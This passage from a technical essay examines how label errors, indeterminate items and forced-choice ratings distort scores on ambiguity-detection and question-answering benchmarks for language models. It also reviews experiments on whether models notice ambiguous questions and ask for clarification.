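With *c* at 0.20 and *f* at 0.05, a model that finds half of the ambiguous items has a measured rate of 14 per cent. If it improves and finds 90 per cent of them, the measured rate rises to 22 per cent. A developer who tried to lower the measured rate could easily make the model worse.

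One-sided errors can also change which model ranks first. Suppose a benchmark has 500 items labelled ambiguous and 500 labelled clear, but 100 of those labelled clear are really ambiguous. A sensitive model flags 95 per cent of the truly ambiguous items and 20 per cent of the truly clear ones, while a cautious model flags 80 per cent and 2 per cent. The cautious model has the higher accuracy under the benchmark's labels (81.2 per cent against 80.0), although the sensitive model would have the higher accuracy if the labels were correct (89.0 per cent against 87.2).

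| | Sensitive model | Cautious model |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, of 500 items correctly labelled "ambiguous" | 475 | 400 |
| Flagged, of 100 ambiguous items labelled "clear" | 95 | 80 |
| Flagged, of 400 items correctly labelled "clear" | 80 | 8 |
| Benchmark score | 80.0% | 81.2% |
| True accuracy | 89.0% | 87.2% |

The cautious model wins on the benchmark because the labels penalise the sensitive one for 95 correct detections.

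### When models and labels share mistakes

Each model in that example finds the ambiguities that annotators missed as often as the ones they listed. In practice, a reading that people overlook may be hard for a model too. Let *b* be the share of items on which the model and the label are both wrong. Then

*s* = *a* − *e* + 2*b*.

The score overstates the model's ability when the model repeats more than half of the label errors (*b* > *e*/2). A model with 90 per cent accuracy, tested on labels of which 15 per cent are wrong, scores 75 per cent if it repeats none of the errors and 95 per cent if all its mistakes repeat them. The 78 per cent from the first formula holds only if the overlap is no larger than chance would produce.

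This can reverse a much larger difference between models. In the next example, 150 of 1,000 labels are wrong. Model A gives the same wrong answer as the label on 15 of these items, the number expected by chance, and Model B does so on 90.

| | Correct on 850 rightly labelled items | Correct on 150 wrongly labelled items | Benchmark score | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 765 | 135 | 78% | 90% |
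| Model B | 790 | 60 | 88% | 85% |

Model B is five points less accurate but scores ten points higher. A researcher who knows only the score *s* and the label error rate *e*, and not how the model answered the mislabelled items, can say only that the true accuracy lies between *s* − *e* and *s* + *e*, capped at 100 per cent. For a score of 78 per cent and an error rate of 15 per cent, the range is 63 to 93 per cent.

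Tests on image benchmarks suggest that label errors often change model rankings less than these examples imply. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) estimated that an average of at least 3.3 per cent of labels were wrong across ten test sets. Correcting or removing the errors in ImageNet and CIFAR-10, its two case studies, did not change how the models ranked.

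*Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examined benchmarks built from images that models had got wrong. Selecting images this way also concentrates label errors. On a sample of 598 images from one of these benchmarks, ImageNet-Hard, accepting corrected answers alongside the original labels raised the best model's accuracy by 10.5 points. The original and corrected rankings had a Kendall's τ of 0.90, so about 5 per cent of model pairs changed order, assuming no ties. On one part of the benchmark, a model's accuracy rose only from 64.3 to 65.3 per cent because two large changes nearly cancelled out. The model gained credit for 26 per cent of the answers first marked wrong, and lost credit for 13 per cent of those first marked right, where the original label had named something that wasn't in the picture.

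Those lost successes are the same kind of shared mistake that helps Model B. Ambiguity benchmarks may be more prone to these mistakes, because an obvious default reading can mislead annotators and models in the same way. The image results don't show how often that happens.

### Why κ is not the error rate

It is tempting to estimate *e* from inter-annotator agreement. However, κ compares annotators with each other, while *e* compares labels with the truth.

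Suppose two annotators each mislabel 15 per cent of items, independently and at the same rate in both classes. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens for 0.85² + 0.15², or 74.5 per cent, of items. If half the items are ambiguous, chance agreement is 50 per cent and κ is 0.49. Subtracting κ from 1 gives 0.51, more than three times the real error rate. If only a tenth of the items are ambiguous, κ falls to about 0.26, though the annotators' error rate is the same. If both annotators mislabel the same items, they always agree, so κ is 1 even though each still mislabels 15 per cent.

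The benchmark's final label can also be more accurate than a single annotator's. If three annotators each make independent errors 15 per cent of the time, their majority vote is wrong only about 6 per cent of the time. Final labels can therefore be fairly accurate even when κ between individual annotators is low.

A model's score can be higher than the rate at which human annotators agree with each other. Two annotators who each mislabel 15 per cent of items agree on 74.5 per cent, but a perfect model agrees with either of them on 85 per cent and with the majority of three such annotators on about 94 per cent. A model will agree with an annotator more often than the annotators agree with each other if it is more accurate than they are and its mistakes are independent of theirs.

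A model can exceed human agreement without being more accurate than people. If it was trained on labels from the same annotators, it may have learned their habits, such as calling obscure questions clear. When a fraction *e* of the benchmark's labels are wrong, a perfect model can score at most 1 − *e*, while a model that reproduces every label error scores 100 per cent.

### When either label would be correct

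Everything so far assumes that each item has one correct label. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. It calls an item indeterminate if it has more than one correct response, and distinguishes two causes, ambiguity and vagueness. The paper calls a task ambiguous if it gives too little information to identify a single reading, so the term also covers some underspecified tasks.

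One example of ambiguity is the question of whether "William is such a Cheesehead!" is derogatory. An American may take it as a fond name for a fan of the Green Bay Packers, an American football team, and answer "no", while a Dutch rater may know the word as a slur from the Second World War and answer "yes". The term "stereotype", by contrast, is vague, because it isn't clear what counts as one.

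Guerdan and colleagues define an item's valid response set as every response that is correct under at least one reasonable reading of the instructions. They define true performance as the share of responses that fall in the valid response set. Standard scoring instead counts a response as correct only if it matches the single gold label.

A synthetic experiment compared the two measures using random data from a causal model of how instructions, human ratings and model responses affect one another. Scoring against one gold label underestimated true performance, and the gap grew with the share of indeterminate items.

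Scoring against a gold label underestimates a model's performance when the gold label is always in the valid response set, because every response that matches it is valid but some valid responses don't match it. Suppose that 30 per cent of yes-or-no items accept both answers and that a model matches the gold label on half of those. If it is right on 90 per cent of the other items, its gold-label score is 0.63 + 0.15 = 0.78, while its true performance is 0.63 + 0.30 = 0.93. The underestimate isn't guaranteed if raters also make mistakes, because a model can then earn points by matching a gold label that no reasonable reading supports.

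In ambiguity detection, an item can be ambiguous without its label being in doubt. "What is the capital of Georgia?" has two readings, so "ambiguous" is correct and "clear" is wrong. Whether the question about the artwork for Pink Floyd's wall counts as ambiguous depends on how plausible the cinematographer reading has to be. If the guidelines don't set a threshold, the item is indeterminate, because either label is defensible.

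True performance can look inflated, because any response to a yes-or-no item that accepts both answers is correct. If 30 per cent of items are of this kind, a program that tossed a coin would get all of them and half of the rest right, for a score of 65 per cent. It therefore helps to report accuracy on the determinate items as well. Guerdan and colleagues don't think evaluators can generally delete the indeterminate items, since many people regard judgements about safety and harm as inherently subjective.

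### An error-adjusted interval for 200 items

Finding the valid response set for every item can take a lot of work, so Guerdan and colleagues propose two ways to bound true performance using partial knowledge. The prevalence bound requires only an estimate of how many items are indeterminate, which evaluators can get from a random sample. The partition bound requires dividing the items into determinate and indeterminate groups, for example by treating items with low rater agreement as indeterminate. In the synthetic experiment, the partition bound was much narrower because it uses more information.

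A hypothetical benchmark has 200 questions, each labelled "ambiguous" or "clear". A model matches the label on 156 questions and differs on 44, so it scores 78 per cent. Reviewers check a random sample of 50 questions and decide that either label would be correct for ten of them. This suggests that the whole benchmark contains about 40 such questions.

The prevalence bound allows for not knowing which 40 items are affected. If the model already matched the label on all of them, accepting both labels changes nothing and its true performance is 156/200. If all 40 are among its 44 apparent mistakes, its true performance is 196/200. The interval is therefore 78 to 98 per cent, which is too wide to be of much use. The estimate of 40 is also uncertain, since ten out of 50 in the sample is compatible with a true share of roughly 11 to 33 per cent. At 33 per cent, about 66 items would be affected,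 which could include all 44 apparent mistakes, so the interval would reach 100 per cent.

For the partition bound, suppose that five annotators labelled each question and divided three to two on exactly 40 of them. The model's results on the two groups are:

| | Questions | Matches | Differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least four annotators agreed | 160 | 132 | 28 |
| Three-to-two split | 40 | 24 | 16 |

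If none of the 16 differences in the second group is a valid response, the score stays at 156/200. If all of them are, it rises to 172/200, so the interval is now 78 to 86 per cent. This interval depends on the questions having been split correctly, which agreement alone can't guarantee.

This method accounts for questions with two correct labels but not for labels that are wrong. Suppose a further check suggests that up to eight of the other 160 labels are errors. Correcting each one could raise or lower the number of matches by one, so the interval widens to 148/200 to 180/200, or 74 to 90 per cent. Sampling error would widen it further if the 200 questions were meant to represent a larger population.

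Two models' intervals can overlap even when their order is certain. Suppose a second model gives the same answers as the first to all 40 contested questions but matches the label on only 126 of the other 160. If we leave aside the eight possible errors, its interval is 75 to 83 per cent, which overlaps with the first model's 78 to 86. But accepting a second label for a contested question helps both models equally, so the first stays six questions ahead. Researchers comparing models should recalculate the difference between their scores, question by question, instead of checking whether their intervals overlap.

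### Choosing a judge when several ratings are correct

Researchers often use a language model as a judge to rate other models' outputs, and they choose the judge by how well it agrees with human ratings. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) tested two ways of collecting those human ratings when several ratings are correct, using 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. In forced-choice rating, each person picks one option, while in response-set rating, each person picks every option that could reasonably apply. The judge selected by agreement with forced-choice ratings performed up to 31 per cent worse than the one selected with response sets.

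Forcing annotators to choose one label loses information that more ratings can't restore. If half the annotators call a question ambiguous and half call it clear, each group may reject the other's label, or everyone may accept both labels and choose one at random. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced-choice ratings determine the response sets (the labels each annotator accepts) only if the instructions specify what annotators should do when they accept more than one.

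They had to simulate the response sets because the human ratings in their datasets were forced choices. They used a parameter, β, for the probability that a rater who chose the negative option would also have accepted the positive one. If 40 per cent of raters choose "toxic" for a comment and β is 0.3, then 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.3, or 58 per cent, would accept "toxic". A filter that removes comments at or above 50 per cent would remove this one, but would keep it if it used only the forced-choice ratings.

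To find realistic values of β, they gave each judge both kinds of instruction and sampled its ratings ten times per item. β varied widely between judges, from 0.1 to 0.53 for ratings of summary fluency. They then varied the human β over this range and tested how well each selected judge reproduced human decisions about what to filter and human estimates of how common a property was.

In the preprint's toxicity task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first of eight models on forced-choice agreement. Mistral Small ranked seventh but was the best judge against the simulated response sets, and Sonnet's filtering decisions were 30 per cent less consistent with the human ones than Mistral Small's. In the fluency task, choosing a judge by one forced-choice measure added 0.28 to the error in the estimated share of fluent summaries. Such reversals were common, but in one comparison on SNLI the same judge came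 first on both the agreement measure and the practical task.

The toxicity result depends on the assumed β. Sonnet is the best judge if β is 0, and the judges' order reverses only when β reaches about 0.3. Guerdan and colleagues consider a value that high plausible because the two judges that agreed best with the human ratings had values of 0.32 and 0.44. But three other judges had values between 0.04 and 0.11, and none of these figures comes from people. The experiment is good evidence that forced-choice ratings can lead researchers to choose the wrong judge, but not that Mistral Small was the better judge of toxicity for these raters.

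A small amount of new data would reduce this uncertainty. In the experiments, 100 paired ratings, each with a forced choice and a response set, were enough to select judges almost as good as those chosen with complete response sets. When researchers are still designing a task, Guerdan and colleagues recommend telling raters how to handle such cases, for instance by adding a "maybe" option for items where both "yes" and "no" are reasonable. On an ambiguity benchmark, this would mean adding a third label for questions that could reasonably count as either ambiguous or clear.

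## Experiments that separate unnoticed ambiguity from faulty labels

A low score on an ambiguity benchmark has at least four explanations. The model may not have noticed the second reading. It may have noticed it and answered anyway. It may have lacked the knowledge to answer under one of the readings. The label or gold set may be wrong, so that the model lost marks for a good answer.

All four explanations are consistent with a model giving only the general release date of the Harry Potter film when the gold set also includes the premiere date. To tell them apart, researchers have to change the task and see what else changes.

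| Explanation | Asked whether the question is ambiguous, the model answers | Asked about each reading separately, the model is | A careful reviewer who hasn't seen the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not notice | "Clear" | Right | Agrees with it |
| Noticed and answered anyway | "Ambiguous" | Right | Agrees with it |
| Lacked the knowledge | Either | Wrong at least once | Agrees with it |
| Faulty label or gold set | Either, and may be right to contradict the label | Right on the readings that people accept | Disagrees with it |

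The explanations can also be true at the same time, since a model may overlook one reading and lack knowledge about another. Asking a model directly whether a question is ambiguous has its own weakness, because it suggests that there is something to find. A model that answers "ambiguous" may have found a reading only because it was prompted to look, or it may give that answer to every question without detecting any ambiguity. The test therefore needs clear questions as well as ambiguous ones.

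### Early results on AmbiEnt and CLAMBER

In 2023, Liu and colleagues asked six language models to write disambiguating rewrites of AmbiEnt's ambiguous items and give the entailment label for each rewrite. Three crowdworkers per item then judged the rewrites without knowing a model had written them. A model got credit for an item if the majority accepted every rewrite as a possible reading and chose the same labels as the model. GPT-4 did best, getting 32 per cent of 50 items correct. ChatGPT got 18 per cent, and the other four models got 10 per cent or less. The dataset's own rewrites had passed a similar check, with nine workers per item, 89.7 per cent of the time.

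Label error can't explain a gap this wide. The workers judged GPT-4's rewrites directly, without comparing them to the gold set, so a faulty label could hurt GPT-4 only if an item had no second reading to find. Workers didn't confirm the dataset's own rewrites on about a tenth of items. If five of the 50 items had no second reading and GPT-4 failed all five, its score on the rest would still be only 16 out of 45, or 36 per cent. Sampling error matters more, but allowing for it still puts GPT-4's true rate between about 21 and 46 per cent. Missing knowledge is also an unlikely cause, because most of the published examples are everyday sentences about things like cats and weddings.

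The prompt identified the ambiguity and gave four worked examples, so the result shows that GPT-4 had difficulty stating the readings, not that it failed to notice the ambiguity. Even 32 per cent may be too high, since some models found a shortcut. For example, one item says that a man always ignores his mother's advice to follow his own dreams, which could mean that he ignores her in order to follow them or that she advises him to follow them. ChatGPT added "and therefore does follow his dreams" to one version and the opposite to the other. Workers can fairly accept both as possible readings, though neither identifies the phrase that causes the ambiguity.

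A second test used true-or-false statements about what a sentence may, cannot or can only mean. GPT-4 answered 63.0 per cent correctly, compared with 50 per cent expected from guessing. For 76 per cent of the pairs of readings, it labelled as true both that the sentence may mean each reading and that it can only mean each reading. Those answers contradict one another regardless of what the gold set contains, so faulty labels cannot explain this failure. The contradictions are also a reason to distrust any single yes-or-no reply as evidence of what a model has detected.

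Labels probably did distort another result in the same paper. Liu and colleagues trained a small model to predict sets of entailment labels and used it to flag ambiguous political claims. It flagged 88.8 per cent of the claims that fact-checkers had described as ambiguous, but only 12.4 per cent of its flags were on such claims. The researchers found that many of the apparent false alarms were ambiguities the fact-checkers hadn't mentioned. One claim put Rhode Island "almost dead last" for the time that murderers must serve before parole, which could mean the shortest time or the longest. Fact-checkers don't have to list every ambiguity, so a claim they didn't describe as ambiguous isn't necessarily clear. The researchers didn't count how many of these apparent false alarms were real ambiguities, so the model's true precision is unknown.

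CLAMBER's results from 2024 are harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues tested ChatGPT and four open models from the Llama 2 and Vicuna families, and judged all five to be of limited practical use for identifying ambiguity, though ChatGPT did best. Showing the models labelled examples and asking them to reason step by step helped only marginally, and may have made the smaller models overconfident. The task asked models to judge whether each query was ambiguous, so a model couldn't lose marks by noticing an ambiguity and answering anyway, but it could lose them by using a different definition of ambiguity. The scores therefore don't distinguish a model that overlooks a real ambiguity from one that calls the question about the invented organism inyidiidae "clear" on the sensible ground that it has one reading.

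All of these models are now several generations old. Huang and colleagues provide a partial update, because their UNDER dataset takes some of its labels from CLAMBER. They tested ten open models on UNDER and on a smaller set of 150 questions that a linguist among them had checked by hand. The table shows the results for the four sizes of Qwen3, a model family from 2025.

| Model | Accuracy on UNDER | Accuracy on the hand-checked set |
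|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.70 | 0.72 |

Guessing would score about 0.50 on UNDER. If errors in the converted labels were the main reason for the low scores, accuracy should rise sharply on the hand-checked questions. The four models gain only two points on average, so most of their disagreement with the labels remains. Qwen3-4B gains six points, which would imply an error rate of about 11 per cent in UNDER under the earlier formula for label error. But the same formula gives a negative rate for Qwen3-14B, and with 150 questions each score has a margin of error of about seven points.

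That is evidence against careless labelling as the main cause. A contested definition could still be the cause, because a single linguist applied one view of how much missing information makes a question underspecified. A model with a stricter threshold would score lower on both sets.

### Rewriting questions with the answer in hand

Huang and colleagues also tried to measure how much unclear questions lower scores on ordinary question-answering benchmarks. They used Qwen3-4B to classify 3,824 questions from four of these benchmarks, and it flagged between 15.9 per cent (TriviaQA) and 53.4 per cent (FRAMES) as underspecified. These shares are rough because nobody has measured the classifier's error rate on these four benchmarks. It was wrong on 29 per cent of UNDER, but its error rate must vary between datasets, because if it had wrongly flagged clear questions at that rate, it would have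 flagged far more of TriviaQA than it did.

GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash both did worse on the flagged questions than on the rest. This gap is weak evidence that underspecification caused the errors, because the flagged questions may also be about harder subjects. The researchers therefore had each model rewrite the flagged questions to remove the underspecification, and had the other model answer the rewrites. They scored the answers with a language model judge and with word-level F1, which measures how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the gold answer.

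| Benchmark | GPT-4o, F1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash, F1 | GPT-4o, judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 37.0 → 57.3 | 38.8 → 50.0 | 58.0 → 73.4 | 54.9 → 68.1 |
| HotpotQA | 34.6 → 51.8 | 41.2 → 50.6 | 42.2 → 61.3 | 45.3 → 60.5 |
| TriviaQA | 75.8 → 83.6 | 76.0 → 74.4 | 84.3 → 92.8 | 84.3 → 87.6 |
| FRAMES | 24.4 → 41.6 | 37.1 → 46.5 | 27.2 → 51.5 | 42.0 → 54.6 |

The one fall, for Gemini on TriviaQA, is probably a matter of phrasing, because the judge's score for the same answers rose.

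The rewriter could have made questions easier as well as clearer, because it saw the gold answer and was instructed to write a question that this answer would settle "without dispute". The gains therefore don't rule out missing knowledge as the reason for many failures, as they would if the rewrites only selected a reading. For example, the question in the paper's title, "Who is the richest club in the championship?", has the gold answer Manchester City. A rewriter could legitimately add a league and a year, but it could also add that the club belongs to Sheikh Mansour, which nearly gives away the answer. The researchers checked for leaks by measuring how many words the rewritten questions share with the answers. They found little overlap, but this check would miss the clue about the owner because it shares no words with the answer.

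Some of the gold answers also look wrong. One question about the Championship, the second tier of English football, has the gold answer Manchester City, a club that plays in the first tier. GPT-4o answered Leicester City, which has recently played in the Championship. Another question asks for the code name of a landing barge that served hot meals, and its gold answer is "Operation Neptune", which was the naval part of the Normandy landings. A rewriter who must make that answer correct has to change what the question asks. The experiment would count the resulting gain as a benefit of clarity, even though it came from repairing a faulty gold set.

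The study also has no control group, since the models rewrote only the flagged questions. If GPT-4o's F1 also rose by 15 points on unflagged Natural Questions items rewritten by a model that had seen their answers, underspecification would account for only about five of the 20 points gained on the flagged ones. A stronger control would rewrite each question to specify a different valid reading, with a different correct answer, and check whether the model's answer changed to match.

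Huang and colleagues rightly call the experiment an upper-bound analysis. Even taken at face value, rewriting reduced GPT-4o's shortfall on the flagged Natural Questions items by only about a third, from 63 points to 43. The experiment also doesn't show whether the models detected any ambiguity, because the prompt called for brief answers and didn't give them the option of asking for clarification.

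### Asking for each reading separately

A fairer test would include a clear version of the request for every reading, regardless of which one the benchmark uses. Xu, Lin and Ma (2026) did this in *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So* for requests that a model has to turn into SQL database queries. One request is for "the average rental price per day" of some films, a phrase that fits two calculations. Suppose one film costs $6 for two days and another costs $6 for six days. Averaging the two daily prices, $3 and $1, gives $2.00. Dividing the average price of $6 by the average rental of four days gives $1.50.

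For each such choice, the researchers prepared three requests that differed only in whether they left the choice open or specified one of the two readings. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the requests, and programs and two reviewing models checked them. Two of the researchers then reviewed the 307 sets that had passed, without seeing any model's answers, and kept only those in which a reasonable analyst could mean either reading. They rejected 24 per cent, which is a fair estimate of the error rate among sets that two language models approve. A further check that real benchmarks also differ on each type of choice left 204 sets.

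The experiment tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The prompt included instructions to state any important assumption that the request didn't settle and to supply SQL for other supported readings.

| Measure | Range across the four models |
|---|---|
| Specific requests answered correctly | 80–98% |
| Open requests on which the model mentioned the choice | 38–70% |
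| Open requests on which it returned both readings, among sets where it could compute both | 15–58% |
| Missed readings that it computed correctly when asked for them alone | 72–94% |

This rules out inability as the reason for most of the misses, since a model that calculates the $1.50 version on request has the necessary skill. Each model called a settled choice open at most once in 204 responses, so the models weren't simply cautious or careless with alternatives.

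Faulty labels are also unlikely to explain much. When the human review is left out, the models returned both readings in 11 to 48 per cent of the sets they could compute, so the result doesn't depend on which sets the researchers kept. Some of the readings may still be implausible, because the reviewers asked what an analyst could mean, not what analysts usually mean. Twenty-two of the sets involve ties, where the request doesn't specify whether to return every row that shares the last place. No model returned both readings for more than one of these. Someone who asks for the ten largest ratios may be happy with ten rows, and a model that supplies them without comment has made a reasonable guess.

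Xu and colleagues conclude that the models can compute the readings but fail to report them, and that they "already hold the other interpretation". The second claim goes further than the evidence. The specific request tells the model what to calculate, so it shows that the model can use the reading once it is supplied, but not that the model identified it when given the open request. Human annotators, too, often accept readings they didn't come up with themselves. "Failure to report" therefore covers both models that didn't identify the other reading and models that identified it but left it out of their answer.

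In 10 to 65 per cent of the sets where a model mentioned the choice between readings and could compute both, it still returned only one, although it had plainly noticed the ambiguity. Where a model didn't mention the choice, it more likely hadn't noticed it, because the prompt included an instruction to state such assumptions, but the omission alone can't prove this.

The researchers also tried having the model list the possible readings in a separate first step, then answer them one by one. On 111 of the sets, Sonnet returned both readings in 78, compared with 64 when it did everything in one step. GPT-6 Sol improved from 47 to 62. The separate step therefore recovered a net 14 of Sonnet's 47 misses and 15 of GPT-6 Sol's 64, leaving most of them. Some of the remaining misses must be errors in the SQL, but the rest look like readings that the model didn't find.

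Results differ on AMBROSIA, Saparina and Lapata's benchmark of ambiguous database questions. Given unambiguous versions of the questions, the same four models could compute only 49 to 66 per cent of the readings they had missed. Between a third and a half of the misses could therefore come from an inability to write the query, or from a fault in the unambiguous question or its reference. Even when a model answered every unambiguous version correctly, it returned all the readings of the ambiguous question only 12 to 28 per cent of the time.

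### Correct answers that the gold set rejects

The same study tested the labels in two standard text-to-SQL benchmarks, BIRD and Spider, which accept one reference query per question. The models answered 49 to 74 per cent of BIRD questions correctly as worded, and 96 to 100 per cent when given an exact description of the reference query.

Like the rewriting experiment, this one shows the model what the gold answer requires, so the gap includes everything that a question leaves unstated. Xu and colleagues treat the gap as an upper limit on the effect of the wording. To break it down, they had Claude Opus 5.5 assign a cause to each failure. It attributed most of them to differences in output columns, words matched to a different column or value, unstated requirements, or chance variation between runs. Given the same evidence, GPT-6 Sol assigned the same cause for 53 per cent of the questions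 (κ = 0.44). It attributed failures on 35 questions to an open choice, compared with 16 for Opus, so the share of failures attributed to ambiguity more than doubled with the change of labeller.

A rescoring of BIRD gives firmer evidence. The researchers found 137 questions whose answers would change if the reference query handled ties, counting or joins differently. Two of the researchers agreed that the changed query was a valid reading of 79 of these questions. The four models gave 316 answers to those 79 questions, and BIRD counted 236 as wrong, but 99 of these matched the other valid reading. Accepting both readings raises accuracy on these questions from 25 to 57 per cent.

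Some of the references look like mistakes rather than one of two defensible choices. For a question about how many banned cards have a white border, BIRD's reference counts 258 database rows, which represent only 89 different cards. Probably no one would want the larger number. For "Who is the tallest superhero?", by contrast, BIRD's reference returns one hero although two are tied, and naming one or both is defensible.

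The effect on BIRD's overall score is small, however, because the 79 questions are about 5 per cent of its development set. A gain of 32 points on them would add less than two points to the total.

*FinInteract* (Wang, Kwok and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a score can shift when only the preferred reading changes. Its 173 questions about company filings each have a "default" answer and an "intended" one. With a search tool, GPT-4o matched the intended answer 12.1 per cent of the time and the default 37.0 per cent. Both scores come from the same outputs, so neither the model's knowledge nor its attention can account for the difference.

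They argue that a conventional benchmark would record the default as the gold answer and so overstate the model's ability threefold. Their own design biases the result towards understating it. They discarded any question on which a model, without the clarifying context, gave the intended answer and reading in at least two of ten attempts, leaving questions on which a model's natural guess is wrong. When five annotators saw a question and the relevant passage, they chose the default reading 66 per cent of the time. If real users interpret questions as these annotators did, a model that gives the default serves most users well, and the 12.1 per cent figure understates how useful it is.

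Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison on 200 AmbigQA questions. They picked one listed reading of each question as the target, and the model had to answer without asking anything.

| Model | Matched the target | Matched any accepted reading | Reported as matching a non-target reading | Matched only a non-target reading (by subtraction) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 31.5% | 72.5% | 55.0% | 41.0% |
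| GPT-4o | 39.0% | 84.0% | 65.5% | 45.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 36.0% | 77.0% | 62.5% | 41.0% |

The reported figures of 55 to 66 per cent must include some answers that also matched the target, because for GPT-4o the two categories add up to 104.5 per cent. An answer can match both if two readings share it, or if the model gives more than one answer. Subtracting the target matches from all accepted answers leaves 41 to 45 per cent that matched only another reading.

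The researchers describe the non-target answers as direct evidence that the models are blind to ambiguity. A comparison with chance suggests otherwise. If a question has *n* equally likely readings and a model knows the answer to each, a single guess will miss the target (*n* − 1)/*n* of the time. Given the shares of AmbigNQ's test questions with two, three, and four or more answers, and again treating the last group as having four, a well-informed guesser would miss on about

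(0.24 × ½ + 0.16 × ⅔ + 0.16 × ¾) / 0.56 ≈ 62 per cent

of ambiguous questions. Among their accepted answers, the three models missed the target 53 to 57 per cent of the time, which is slightly better than this guesser. A person who saw every reading but could give only one answer would do about as badly. The experiment therefore can't tell a model that didn't notice from one that noticed and had to choose.

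When the researchers told the models which reading of an AmbigQA question they meant, accuracy rose to 49.5 per cent for GPT-4o-mini, 68.5 for GPT-4o and 62.0 for GPT-5-mini. GPT-4o scored about 30 points lower without this information. Even with it, 31.5 per cent of GPT-4o's answers were wrong because of missing knowledge, faulty gold answers or grading errors. On the financial questions in *FinInteract*, where the model also got a passage containing both figures, supplying the reading raised the three OpenAI models tested to between 93 and 95 per cent. Missing knowledge is a serious problem on AmbigQA but hardly any problem on *FinInteract*.

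### Flagging an ambiguity and asking about it

*Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) is the most direct test of the explanation that models notice ambiguity and answer anyway. Su and Cardie gave ten models 1,000 AmbigQA questions, of which the dataset labels 575 ambiguous and 425 clear, along with the 2,460 disambiguating rewrites of the ambiguous ones. The models answered the questions in one condition and judged whether each was ambiguous in another. The table shows results for six of the models, run without retrieved passages.

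| Model | Flagged, ambiguous questions | Flagged, clear questions | Flagged, rewrites | Asked for clarification, ambiguous questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 52.2% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 65.4% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 5.7% | 0.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 37.1% | 2.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 61.5% | 4.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 49.4% | 1.9% |

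Su and Cardie conclude that models often recognise ambiguity but seldom act on it. The last column clearly shows that they seldom act on it. The evidence that they recognise it is weaker than it looks, because most of the models that flagged many ambiguous questions also flagged many clear ones. All ten models score between 51 and 62 per cent when each model's accuracy is averaged over the two classes, and guessing would score 50. Haiku flagged ambiguous questions only seven percentage points more often than clear ones.

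These figures depend on AmbigQA's labels, so some of the apparent false alarms could be correct responses to ambiguities the annotators missed. The rewrites help test this because they should contain far fewer hidden ambiguities than the questions labelled clear. If missed ambiguities caused most of the false alarms, models should flag the rewrites much less often than those questions. However, GPT-4.1 flagged the two sets at almost the same rate, and GPT-4o and Sonnet flagged the rewrites slightly more often. Every model except GPT-4, which seldom flagged anything, flagged between 37 and 65 per cent of the rewrites.

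The rewrites aren't a perfect control, since Tang and colleagues found that some of AmbigNQ's rewrites are still ambiguous. But about half of them would have to be ambiguous to justify GPT-4.1's flags, so over-flagging is a better explanation. The prompt may have encouraged it by defining an ambiguous question to include any that "could refer to different entities, time periods, or contexts". Qwen2.5-14B is an exception because it flagged questions labeled clear almost as often as those labeled ambiguous, and flagged the rewrites much less. We would see this pattern if annotators had missed ambiguity in the questions they labeled clear, but also if the model tended to treat longer, more detailed questions as clear.

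GPT-4.1 flagged ambiguous questions 24 percentage points more often than clear ones, so it had some ability to tell them apart, but it asked for clarification on only 0.3 per cent of them. For at least part of that 24-point difference, the model detected the ambiguity when asked about it and otherwise answered anyway. Answering anyway isn't necessarily a fault, because the instructions in the answering condition were to answer the question directly. If GPT-4o had asked for clarification on every question it was inclined to flag, it would have interrupted people on 62 per cent of the clear questions. The result for GPT-4 fits either a failure to detect ambiguity or an unusually high threshold for calling something ambiguous.

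Retrieved Wikipedia passages should help models match AmbigQA's labels if those labels depend on what Wikipedia contains. With passages, GPT-4o flagged fewer of the clear questions as ambiguous (35.8 per cent), but also fewer of the ambiguous ones (62.4 per cent). Its average accuracy across the two classes rose only from 59 to 63 per cent. Su and Cardie suspect that models treat a relevant passage as a sign that the question is answerable, instead of checking the passage for a second interpretation of the question.

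Their results also show how much a model's lack of knowledge limits scores that require a full list of answers. GPT-4.1 answered 55.0 per cent of the rewrites correctly, but got every rewrite right for only 21.4 per cent of the ambiguous questions. Even if it had noticed every ambiguity, it could have matched the complete gold set for only about a fifth of these questions, or a quarter with retrieved passages.

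*FinInteract* reports a failure that none of the four explanations covers, in which a model detects that information is missing and asks for it, but doesn't use the reply. The prompt let models ask a simulated user yes-or-no questions. GPT-4o did so on 99 per cent of the items, asking nearly five questions on average, but its accuracy was only 4.6 per cent. In 87 per cent of its errors, it asked for details again instead of committing to an answer, even though the user had already replied. The task is hard for people too. Two annotators with financial training, each allowed one question per item, were right 30 per cent of the time on a sample of 50 items.

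A model's internal activations might show whether it represents an ambiguity that its answer doesn't mention. Wang and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on the activations of two open models. The probe predicted whether a question's ambiguity concerned the part of the company or the definition of the measure. It was right 80 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for always guessing the more common type. They interpret this as a sign that the models represent the ambiguity without acting on it. But a question about "operating income" uses different words from one about growth rates, so the probe could have picked up the topic alone. In a related test, they compared activations for a question with and without its clarifying context, but these inputs differ in length and vocabulary. Wang and colleagues acknowledge both problems. To test whether a model detects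 an ambiguity it doesn't mention, they would need to match the inputs for length and wording, then alter the internal signal and see whether the model starts to produce clarifying questions.
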